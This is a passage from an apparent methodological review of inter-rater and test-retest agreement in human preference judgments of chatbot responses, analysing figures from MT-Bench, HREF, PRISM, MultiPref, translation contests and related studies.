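The kappas for these three rates are 0.61, 0.72 and 0.67. Each implies that raters would agree about 50% of the time by chance, although the site has four buttons. Either the researchers dropped ties before calculating agreement or the raters hardly ever chose a tie, so these rates are best compared with other rates that exclude ties.

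*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is an arena for questions about scientific literature, with answers that cite papers. Most of the early votes came from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. For 400 of their comparisons, a second expert from a closely related field judged the same two answers. The two experts agreed 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. Ties and "both bad" votes made up 11% of all votes on the site, so ties had less effect here than in many other studies.

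Agreement ranged from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. With 100 comparisons per discipline, this difference could be due to chance.

The site later opened to the wider research community, and three of the researchers reviewed 150 of the new votes, 50 each. They did not know enough about the subject to assess 17 of the votes. Of the remaining 133, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. They would probably have chosen differently on more than the 9% they called wrong, because they were assessing votes already cast and could call one acceptable even if they slightly preferred the other answer.

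### MT-Bench

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because researchers write the prompts and can have several people judge the same answers. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions for MT-Bench, each with a follow-up, and collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant. The 58 raters were mostly graduate students.

The agreement rates given earlier, 63% with ties kept and 81% with ties dropped, are for the first question in each conversation. They are based on 721 and 479 votes. For the follow-up questions, the rates were 67% and 82%. The first-question figures imply roughly this breakdown:

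| Two raters' verdicts | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Both chose the same response | 54% |
| Both called a tie | 9% |
| One called a tie and the other chose a response | 24% |
| They chose opposite responses | 13% |

About two thirds of the disagreements were over whether either answer was better, rather than which one. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, more often than the raters agreed with each other. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some may have missed a flaw that GPT-4 pointed out, while others may have deferred to a confident explanation.

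In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) reanalyzed the 761 MT-Bench examples that at least two people had rated. Krippendorff's alpha between human raters was 0.478, while accuracy, which measures how often votes match the human majority, was 0.827. They conclude that accuracy overstates agreement because it ignores agreement by chance. Accuracy is also higher because a person's own vote normally counts towards the majority, which makes the majority easier to match than another person's vote.

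Haldar and Hockenmaier's alpha of 0.478 corresponds to about the same level of agreement as the 63% that Zheng and colleagues found. It lies between the two values that the breakdown above gives, which are about 0.43 if all disagreements count equally and about 0.52 if a tie counts as halfway between the two responses.

### Four raters per pair in HREF

For *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected four judgments on each of 1,752 pairs of responses. One response in each pair came from the large model Llama-3.1-405B, and the other came from one of 32 models of very different sizes. The 16 raters had university degrees and had judged at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly in a qualifying test. They spent about three minutes on each pair and called a tie 4.9% of the time.

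In HREF, one rater matched the most common choice of the other three 67.0% of the time. Two individual raters would agree less often, because a majority of three is more predictable than one person. Ignoring ties, their agreement would be between 62% and 67%, depending on how unevenly disagreement is spread across pairs of responses. That is well below the 81% for MT-Bench with ties dropped. HREF raters rarely used the tie button, so many of their choices were probably between responses that MT-Bench raters would have called equal.

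Agreement also depended on the task:

| Task | How often one rater matched the other three |
|---|---|
| Questions answered from general knowledge | 59.5% |
| Brainstorming | 62.6% |
| Summarization | 63.4% |
| Questions answered from a given text | 71.9% |
| Extracting information from a text | 73.8% |
| Reasoning about numerical data | 74.3% |

Raters agreed more often when they could check the answer against a text or a table. For questions answered from general knowledge, a rule that always chose the shorter response matched the majority's choice 61.6% of the time, slightly more often than a human rater did. On these questions, raters seem to have shared little beyond a preference for shorter responses. Lyu and colleagues suggest that raters weigh content, detail and tone differently when a task is open-ended.

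### Research ideas

Research ideas are harder to judge than most chatbot answers because nobody knows yet whether they will work. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested their system, in which several AI agents debate a research proposal. Two researchers in language processing read four proposals on each of ten topics, one from this system and three from rivals. They ranked the proposals on novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness, with ties allowed. Ma and colleagues converted the rankings into 150 comparisons between their system and the rivals.

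The two researchers gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 58%. The interval is wide because all 150 comparisons come from ten topics. On another 46%, one called a tie and the other had a preference. They preferred opposite proposals on the remaining 10%.

One of the two raters called 30% to 83% of pairs ties, depending on the criterion, while the other never called more than 17% ties. On clarity, they gave the same verdict only 20% of the time but never preferred opposite proposals. They rarely contradicted each other, but this is weak evidence of agreement because a rater who calls many ties has few chances to contradict the other. If the researchers had dropped ties, the agreement rate would have been at most 81%, about the same as for MT-Bench.

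Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, studied the same kind of task with more people, asking 105 computer scientists to compare research ideas in their own fields. The site supplied the tasks, so different people could judge the same pair, and at least two people judged each of 3,888 pairs. Raters of the same pair agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, and slightly less often on novelty (54.4%) and feasibility (53.8%).

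Krippendorff's alpha for overall quality was 0.61, although the agreement rate was only 56.8%. Alpha can be this high because Chen and colleagues treated a tie as half a vote for each side, so a tie counts as only a partial disagreement with a preference. If all disagreements counted equally, alpha could be no higher than 0.42, even with four possible verdicts. If a quarter to a third of verdicts were ties or "both bad", the two figures imply that people preferred opposite ideas on only about 3% to 5% of pairs. As in the smaller study, most disagreements were probably about whether there was a difference worth reporting. The ranking of models changed little when the researchers left out half of the raters.

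### Professionals judging work in their own field

*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests models on tasks from a range of occupations. Experts from the relevant occupation compared finished pieces of work, such as reports, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. On the 220 tasks OpenAI made public, the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

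The GDPval experts agreed slightly less often than OpenAI's hired labelers did on short summaries of Reddit posts in 2020. Expertise may still help, because the GDPval tasks are much longer and leave more room for differences in professional judgment. But even people who knew the subject and spent an hour on a comparison disagreed more than a quarter of the time.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians graded the correctness of single answers instead of comparing two. On a core set of 200 questions answered by five models, pairs of physicians gave the same grade 84.1% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.61. Raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance, differed most for the weakest models. Fewer than 17% of those models' answers were correct, so physicians who graded nearly everything as wrong would often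 have matched by chance. The physicians agreed far less on how difficult the questions were, with an alpha of 0.21.

*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) reports unusually high agreement between raters whose job was to check chatbot responses and who had no clinical training. For each of 120 questions about health checkups, they chose between an answer from a single model and one from a system of several cooperating agents. They agreed on 110 questions (92%), possibly because the two systems differed in ways that are easy to see. Their agreement does not show that they picked the medically better answer.

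Studies of lawyers mostly measure agreement on scores. For *GreekBarBench* (2025), two licensed lawyers scored models' answers to 87 Greek bar exam questions for their use of facts, cited law and legal analysis. Their scores had an alpha of 0.74. For *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored 50 exam answers, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.70. A correlation ignores differences in strictness, so it would still be 1 if one expert always gave two points less than another.

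Neither figure can be used to calculate how often two lawyers would prefer the same answer. Two lawyers whose scores are usually close could still often disagree about which of two similar answers is better.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) collected comparisons from 51 lawyers, who made 1,530 judgments on 30 legal tasks. For each task, the researchers prompted a model to write 50 versions of an answer at each of several set levels of quality. Each lawyer received a random version, so two lawyers who judged the same task usually read different texts. This lets researchers test whether lawyers can recognize the intended quality without the result depending on the wording of one answer. However, few pairs of lawyers compared the same two texts, which is necessary for calculating an agreement rate.

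### Unequal and near-equal models

People probably agree more often when one model is much better than the other, because its response will usually be better too. Zheng and colleagues found this pattern between GPT-4 and human raters on MT-Bench. With ties dropped, GPT-4 and the raters agreed about 70% of the time when two models had similar win rates and nearly 100% of the time when the win rates were furthest apart. OpenAI's researchers also agreed with each other more often on easy pairs of Reddit summaries than on hard ones.

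The Chatbot Arena check is a weaker test of this idea because its two pairings were almost equally close. The experts agreed with each other 10 percentage points more often when GPT-4-Turbo faced Llama-2-13B than when it faced GPT-3.5-Turbo. But on average they preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 88% of battles against Llama-2-13B and 86% of those against GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Neither pairing was closely matched, but arenas often compare closely matched models. Chatbot Arena showed similar models together more often because their relative rankings were the least certain. *RSI Arena* did the same from its third day. Visitors to these sites therefore probably agree with a second rater less often than the 73% to 83% found in the Chatbot Arena check.

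However, two models with equal win rates can write very different responses to the same prompt. One may be better at mathematics and the other at poetry, or each may fail on different programming tasks. Raters could then agree on nearly every battle even though each model wins half of them. This may be why agreement was above 80% in BigCodeArena, although all ten models were among the best at the time. Raters can easily choose between a program that runs and one that crashes, regardless of how the models rank overall.

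## How often the same rater reverses a judgment

Researchers have often measured agreement between raters, but they have rarely asked one person to compare the same two language model responses twice. In the most direct test, ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same response as before 68% of the time. Translation contests, scores given to single responses and other language tasks provide less direct evidence.

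### How a retest works

To run a retest, a researcher has to store both responses, because a model given the same prompt again will usually write something different. The rater compares the two responses and, after a delay, compares them again without seeing their first judgment. If ties are allowed, a rater who first chose response A can either reverse that judgment by choosing B or change it to a tie.

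Memory tends to make self-agreement too high, because raters who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent or to avoid rereading. Researchers therefore put other work or time between the two judgments. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, put at least 12 other items between them within a single session. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a study of how people mark mistakes in machine translations, had its annotators mark the same documents again two months later.

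A long delay between judgments limits the effect of memory but gives the rater time to change. A rater may be tired on the second day or in a different mood. Someone who skimmed the responses the first time and has since learned through practice to check facts will reverse some choices for good reasons, and the measured reversal rate includes those reversals too.

The order of the responses also affects measured self-agreement. Suppose a rater picks the left-hand response on one pair in ten without really comparing the two, and is perfectly consistent on the rest. Self-agreement is 100% if the researcher repeats each pair in its original order, but 90% if the researcher swaps the sides. The second figure better measures how consistently the rater judges the texts, but it is not comparable with a rate from a retest without swapping.

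Self-agreement also depends on what the researcher asks. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, reports on one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "negotiation". The expert did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Between readings, kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions, even though the expert had devised the list of functions. One expert reading myths can't show how consistent people are when they compare chatbot responses, but the result does show that a rater can be much less consistent on one question than on another about the same texts.

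### Ten people, three days and 75 comparisons

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examined whether people like chatbot responses that draw on stored personal information. Participants recruited through Prolific built a profile from their own ChatGPT history and recent experiences. They then compared pairs of responses to queries from that history. The same model wrote both responses, once with access to some of the person's stored details and once without. Participants rated which response they would prefer to receive on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

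Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the stored pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. The researchers counted a repeat as consistent if the participant preferred the same response, whether strongly or slightly. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| First choice | Same response preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
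| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

These intervals are too narrow because they treat the 75 comparisons as independent, when they came from only ten people. If some people are more consistent than others, one unusual participant can move the result by several points. A correlation of just 0.1 between repeats by the same person would widen the interval for all comparisons to about 54–80%.

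Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones, which makes sense because a small change of mind is enough to undo a slight preference. But the difference of 15 percentage points has a 95% interval of about −7 to 37, so these data alone cannot establish that strong preferences are more stable. The researchers still relied on this difference when they chose to test their reward model only on strong preferences.

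The 24 of 75 comparisons (32%) in which participants did not repeat their first choice may include changes to a tie, so the reversal rate may be lower than 32%. "About the same" seems to have still been available the second time, and the paper does not separate changes to a tie from reversals. None of the first choices was a tie, because the two groups in the table account for all 75 comparisons. In the main dataset, 148 of 821 judgments (18%) were ties, so the researchers probably repeated only pairs on which the participant had stated a preference.

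If participants also called ties on 18% of the repeats, about 14 of the 24 failures would be moves to a tie and about 10 would be reversals. The reversal rate would then be about 14%, and self-agreement with ties dropped would be about 83%. But people who had a preference three days earlier may call fewer ties, in which case more of the failures were reversals. The reversal rate is probably between 14% and 32%.

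Ties also lower how often participants would repeat their first choice by guessing. If they had answered at random the second time, calling a tie 18% of the time, they would have chosen the same response as before on 41% of pairs, not 50%. The 58.6% for slight preferences is therefore further above chance than it looks, but with only 29 comparisons, the lower end of its interval is also 41%.

The way the study selected response pairs could have raised self-agreement. For each participant, a language model screened 100 candidate pairs and picked the 15 in which the stored details made the largest difference. Responses that differ this much should be easier to tell apart, and so easier to judge the same way twice. But some queries concerned short-term plans, which could have lowered self-agreement. One participant had asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon, and another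 whether to watch some films in one sitting or spread them over the week. Someone who returns to such a question three days later may care about different things in the answer.

Participants in this study judged answers to their own questions both times, which is an advantage over the arena checks, where a second rater had to guess what the visitor wanted. But nobody else judged the same pairs with the same needs in mind, so there is no agreement rate between raters to compare with the 68%. We therefore can't tell how much more often these participants agree with themselves than they would with a stranger.

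### Translation judges

Organizers of machine-translation contests collected repeated comparisons long before today's chatbots existed. *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2013) describes a contest between systems that translated news stories. Each judge saw a sentence, a reference translation and the outputs of five systems, and ranked the outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each ranking gave ten pairwise comparisons. The organizers collected more than 940,000 comparisons from researchers who had entered the contest and workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

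Some judges compared the same two outputs more than once, so the organizers could calculate kappa between different judges and between each judge's earlier and later verdicts. A tie counted as a third possible verdict. The table gives unweighted averages over the ten language pairs.

| Judges in 2013 | Kappa with each other | Kappa with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Paid workers | 0.26 | 0.47 |
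| Both groups together | 0.25 | 0.49 |

For every language pair, judges agreed with themselves more than with each other. In the combined data, kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.30 between judges and from 0.29 to 0.58 for repeats by the same judge. If we assume a fifth of verdicts were ties, these values mean that judges gave the same verdict as another judge about 52% of the time and repeated their own about 67% of the time. The second figure happens to be close to the 68% for chatbot responses.

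The resemblance doesn't mean much, because the tasks and conditions were so different. Judges ranked five versions of one sentence at a time, making quick decisions about short and sometimes garbled texts. The software also drew the five systems at random, so a pair could reappear next to different outputs, which may have changed how it looked. The gap between the two columns does carry over. Judges were inconsistent over time, but they also differed from each other in some stable way, so inconsistency alone did not explain their disagreements.

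Researchers were more consistent with their own earlier judgments than paid workers were for eight of the ten language pairs. Bojar and colleagues suggest that workers may have rushed the task or that researchers recognized features of systems they knew well. Recognizing a system would raise researchers' self-agreement without making them better judges of translations.

The contest also shows that a small retest can be misleading. In 2012, the self-agreement kappa for Spanish-to-English translation was 1.000, which means perfect consistency, but the organizers explain that they had very little data for that pair. In 2013, with far more judgments, the kappa was 0.575.

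### Repeated scores in chatbot data

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used PRISM, a 2024 dataset collected by others, in which people talked with language models and scored the responses on a 100-point scale. They searched for pairs of scores that the same person had given to nearly identical content, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. Of the 683 pairs they found, 136 (20%) were inconsistent.

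The prompts were identical in all but one of the 136 cases, but the responses were identical in only 65. The other 71 were not true repeats, because the person scored two different texts and may have had a reason to prefer one. Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 65 to the 44 in which the same model had written both copies. In those 44, the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35.

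In the most striking case, a user wrote "Hello", the model offered its help, and one rater scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rater gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about burying a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game.

The 44 cases show that large changes happen. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the cases can't be used to estimate how common such changes are, because they selected cases where the scores were far apart. An estimate would also require the number of identical responses that people scored within 15 points of each other.

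The 44 are also probably not all retests in the usual sense. In one, a user thanked the model for its advice, the model replied that it was happy to have given tips on investing money, and the user scored two identical copies of that reply 100 and 50. To have scored them on separate occasions, the user would have had to type the same sentence in two conversations and get the same reply word for word. It seems more likely that both copies appeared in one conversation, perhaps as two options shown together. A person scoring two identical texts side by side may give them different scores just to pick one.

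Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by what they thought caused the change. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", a survey research term for answers that people give without having an opinion, including all 18 cases with generic content such as greetings and thanks. They classed another 14 as preferences that the person had formed on the spot. One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. A reader could find such a reply either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt. They considered the remaining case a real but unsettled opinion.

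The researchers based this sorting on what each text said and could not observe why anyone's score changed. If a rater entered the wrong score for the greeting by accident, the change would look the same as if the rater had no opinion about it.

The paper also reports that a typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. The higher figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, 55% of which had scores at least 15 points apart. Those pairs apparently have similar prompts but not necessarily similar responses. A rater who gave a good answer 90 and a bad answer to the same question 40 would then count as inconsistent, even though those scores don't conflict.

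Even a clean retest of scores would not give a reversal rate, because a preference depends on which response scores higher, not on how much each score changes. Suppose a person scores response A 80 and response B 60 on Monday, then gives them 60 and 40 on Thursday. Both scores fell by 20 points, but the person still prefers A. If Monday's scores had been 62 and 60, a three-point change in one of them could have reversed the preference.

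The the paper's second dataset, PluriHarms, is less like a comparison task, since 100 people rated how harmful individual prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from wording. The same person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

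No one rated the same prompt twice, so some of these differences may reflect the prompts' wording. On average, people rated the first reactor prompt 80 and the second 65, so as a group they saw a difference that the researchers did not. Less consistent raters also tended to give lower harm ratings, which is partly why leaving out the least consistent changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

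### Similarity ratings that hardly changed

Repeated ratings were much steadier in the study by Qiu and colleagues, which had eight annotators rate the similarity of two chatbot responses on a five-point scale. Each annotator saw three of their pairs a second time with the order reversed. Annotators rated overall similarity in the first round. A day later, they rated the same pairs for similarity of meaning and of form, with new repeats in each round.

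| Question | Same rating on repeat | Within one point on repeat | Two annotators within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78.1% |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84.1% |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 81.5% |

No annotator changed a repeated rating by more than one point, while two different annotators were more than a point apart on 16% to 22% of pairs. As with the translation judges, people's ratings were closer to their own earlier ratings than to other people's. However, there were only 24 repeats per question. Even if annotators changed their ratings by more than a point on one repeat in ten, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no such change in 24 repeats.

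Some of this consistency may be due to memory, because annotators saw both copies in the same session. The reversed order and the items in between made the first copy harder to remember, though. Readers can also judge similarity by checking whether both responses use lists or make the same points, but they have no such check for which response is better.

The contrast with the memory study comes partly from how the researchers counted. Annotators gave exactly the same rating for overall similarity on 67% of repeats, close to the 68% in the memory study. Qiu and colleagues describe the remaining third as changes of a single point. The memory study counted even a one-point change from "A slightly better" to "about the same" as a failure. If its participants mostly made changes this small, they may have been nearly as steady as the similarity annotators, but the published counts do not show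 how large the changes were.

### Why the evidence is thin

The only direct figure for comparisons of model responses therefore comes from ten people. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed other work in language processing and found that self-agreement figures are scarce there too. It also reports exploratory experiments on four language tasks, in which annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time. That is somewhat below the 32% in the memory study, but these annotators were labeling texts, not choosing between two responses.

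Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM and PluriHarms because the datasets developers use more widely seldom contain repeat judgments by the same person. To developers who buy one label per pair, a second label from the same person seems an even worse use of money than one from someone new. Public arenas also have difficulty collecting repeat judgments because a visitor who votes once may never return.

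Researchers can test a language model's consistency far more easily than a person's, because they can ask it the same question as often as they like. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models judged each of 29 pairs of responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair.

Some papers report high reliability without asking anyone to judge the same pair twice. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared two ways of placing an advertisement in a chatbot's response. The researchers repeatedly divided the judgments into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.966 when the advertisement had no label and 0.975 when it did. This shows that another batch of judgments would give similar averages, but individual raters could still reverse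 their judgments, since random changes of mind largely cancel in an average.

A fairly small study could estimate self-agreement much more precisely. If the true rate is near 68%, about 930 independent repeats would give a margin of error of 3 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the 75 repeats in the memory study. To test reliably whether strong preferences are 15 points more stable than slight ones, researchers would need roughly 150 repeats of each kind. They would need more if each person contributed many comparisons. The memory study paid $14 an hour for sessions of about half an hour. At that rate, with ten comparisons per session, 930 repeats would cost around $650. Researchers would also have to pay for the original judgments and get the same people to come back.

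## Why raters disagree

Two raters who choose different responses may have different tastes, or they may have understood the task differently. One of them may have made a mistake, or might have chosen differently on another day. The cause matters because collecting more labels averages out independent mistakes but cannot settle whether a chatbot should write long answers or short ones.

MultiPref, the dataset with four raters per pair, includes a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response has 356 words and the other 53. Suppose the first rater likes short answers on any subject. The second takes a "better" response to mean a more informative one and picks the long response. The third prefers the short response but clicks the wrong button. The fourth usually likes detail but is tired and picks the short one. The dataset would show two votes for each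 response but not the four different reasons behind them.

The fourth rater's kind of variation is called "occasion noise". Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book of that name, illustrates it with court judges. A judge who is tired or hurried one day and rested the next may treat the same case somewhat differently.

### Causes assigned by reading the responses

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of the clear disagreements they had counted in MultiPref (39% of pairs) and HelpSteer2 (24%). They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 of these pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then assigned causes to another 50 pairs from each. A pair can have several causes, so each column below adds up to more than 100%.

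| Cause | What the raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | Which valid reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
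| Errors | False or broken content in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusing or refusing differently | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Refusals because the model says it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues think most disagreements between raters reflect "individual predilections", not errors. They base this on the finding that factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreements.

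However, the researchers assigned the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the raters for their reasons or having them judge the pairs again. The "errors" in the table are errors in the responses, which a rater may overlook or forgive. The list has no category for a rater who skims both responses or clicks the wrong button. If a rater picked at random between the two necklace answers, a researcher would probably attribute the resulting disagreement to verbosity.

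The researchers also often differed over which causes applied. Kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With samples of 50 to 100 pairs, a frequency of 38% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 10 to 13 percentage points.

How often raters disagree does not show why they disagree either. If the four raters on each MultiPref pair had the same taste and each independently made a mistake on 12% of pairs, then, ignoring ties, at least one would disagree with the others on about 40% of pairs, close to the 39% that Zhang and colleagues found. With three raters per pair, as on most of HelpSteer2, a mistake rate of 9% would produce disagreement on about 25%. Mistakes probably don't explain all the disagreement, but these percentages alone cannot rule that out.

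Research on a simpler task suggests that raters would explain their disagreements differently from researchers. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) classified the reasons for disagreement using the annotators' own written explanations. Agreement with an earlier classification by linguists was low, with an alpha of 0.30. In about 13% of the data, annotators gave the same label even though they had understood the text differently.

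*VariErr NLI* (2024) had annotators check their own labels and explanations, and then each other's. Fewer items had more than one label after annotators checked their own work, and far fewer after they checked each other's. The researchers conclude that variation in labels often conceals errors. The self-check is better evidence for this, because colleagues may also reject an unusual but valid reading.

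### Changing the question instead of the rater

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 people on a graduate computer science course judged pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset in two ways. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on its own and, at a different time, chose the better of the two or said that neither was better. Two people judged each of the 720 pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked the raters about "quality" and deliberately left its meaning open.

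Two people choosing directly between responses gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs. A person's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own scores on 60%. Switching between scoring and choosing therefore changed the verdict about as often as switching raters did. Many of these mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other. People chose the response they scored lower on 12% of pairs, while two people chose opposite responses on 19%.

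Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that pairs with strong disagreement in one format rarely had it in the other. They infer that few pairs are ambiguous however the question is asked. But only two people judged each pair, so whether a pair shows disagreement depends heavily on which two they were, and the overlap could be small even if some pairs do divide people.

More specific questions do not always increase agreement. The annotators in the similarity study by Qiu and colleagues agreed much more about whether two responses had a similar form (alpha 0.606) than about whether they were similar overall (0.373). The question about similarity of meaning was also narrower than the overall question, but agreement on it was slightly lower (0.329).

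### Separating stable differences from inconsistency

Researchers can find out how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between people by having the same raters judge the same pairs twice. Let *p*(*r*, *i*) be the probability that rater *r* chooses response A on pair *i*, with no tie option. The rater chooses A both times with probability *p*² and B both times with probability (1 − *p*)². Averaged over raters and pairs, this gives

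Self-agreement = 1/2 + 2 × average of (*p*(*r*, *i*) − 1/2)²

For two different raters drawn at random, *p*(*r*, *i*) gives way to the average probability for the pair across all raters, *m*(*i*):

Agreement between raters = 1/2 + 2 × average of (*m*(*i*) − 1/2)²

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

Self-agreement − agreement between raters = 2 × variance of *p*(*r*, *i*) across raters, averaged over pairs

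If all raters have the same probability of choosing A on a given pair, the variance between raters is zero, and people agree with each other as often as they agree with their own earlier choices. A large gap between these two rates of agreement means that different people reliably lean towards different responses.

For example, suppose 60% of raters like detail and choose the long necklace answer with probability 0.9. The other 40% like brevity and choose it with probability 0.2. Raters in the first group repeat their choice 82% of the time and those in the second group 68%, so average self-agreement is 76.4%. The average probability of choosing the long answer is 0.62, so two different raters agree 0.62² + 0.38² = 52.9% of the time. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with another rater is 23.5 percentage points, which is twice the variance in raters' probabilities of choosing the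 long answer (0.1176). Two raters disagree 47.1% of the time, so stable differences between raters account for about half of their disagreement. The rest would remain even if both raters in each pair had the same tendencies.

This calculation separates the four causes into two groups but can't distinguish the causes within each group. Lasting differences in taste and in how people read the task widen the gap between self-agreement and agreement between raters, as do mistakes that only some raters always make, such as never checking facts. One-off slips and changes of mood lower self-agreement. A mistake that everyone makes every time raises both rates, and the calculation can't detect it.

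Abercrombie and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement in their text-labeling experiments. Sixteen people labeled 50 texts for each of four tasks, then labeled them again two weeks later. The last column is the gap divided by the disagreement between people. This ratio also applies to the tasks with three labels, where the gap equals the sum of the variances for each label.

| Task | Agreement between people | Self-agreement | Disagreement due to stable differences |
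|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |

On three of the four tasks, more than 80% of the disagreement between annotators was inconsistency that also appeared when the same person labelled a text again. Individual annotators repeated between 67.5% and 81.5% of their labels, so the inconsistency didn't come from just a few careless people. But Abercrombie and colleagues had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, and people may also be least sure of their own answers on those texts.

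Stable differences between raters were largest when they judged whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers usually treat as a factual question. Some raters may have applied a stricter standard of "follows" both times they judged an item. Abercrombie and colleagues expected that items would be subjective if people disagreed with each other but gave the same answer when asked again. They had two researchers classify the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these classes did not predict either kind of agreement. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47.

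Psychologists have long used retests in this way to study how people judge faces. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, participants rated the same faces twice. On average, their ratings of how dominant a face looked correlated at 0.62 with their own earlier ratings but only 0.37 with other people's. For gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, so people mostly shared a standard. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* cites an earlier study by Hönekopp, which found that only about half of the stable variation in attractiveness ratings is shared between people.

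The formula assumes that a rater's two judgments are independent. Memory of the first judgment makes stable differences look larger than they are, and learning between the two judgments makes them look smaller. One practitioner interviewed by Harvey and colleagues said people's understanding of what they are labeling changes as they work.

### Why figures from different studies do not combine

The formula works only if both rates come from the same pairs, raters and tie rule. Combining rates from different studies can give very different answers. Self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was 68%, and the screened InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives −5 percentage points, which is impossible for a variance. Using the rough estimate of 83% for self-agreement without ties, and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's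 researchers and crowdworkers, gives 20 points.

The studies used different raters and different pairs, so neither gap measures taste. For example, participants in the memory study judged answers to their own questions, while the InstructGPT contractors judged answers to other people's.

The 2013 translation contest allows a closer comparison, because both rates come from the same pool of judges. Judges agreed with each other an estimated 52% of the time and with their own earlier judgments 67% of the time, which would mean that about a third of the disagreement between judges came from stable differences between them. But the pairs that one judge happened to see twice were not necessarily the same pairs that several judges saw.

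### Nine ratings of each response

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 conversations from PRISM, each with two possible responses. Participants rated both responses from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then chose one or called a tie. Half of the participants read the responses and half heard them in a synthetic voice. About nine people in each group rated each response.

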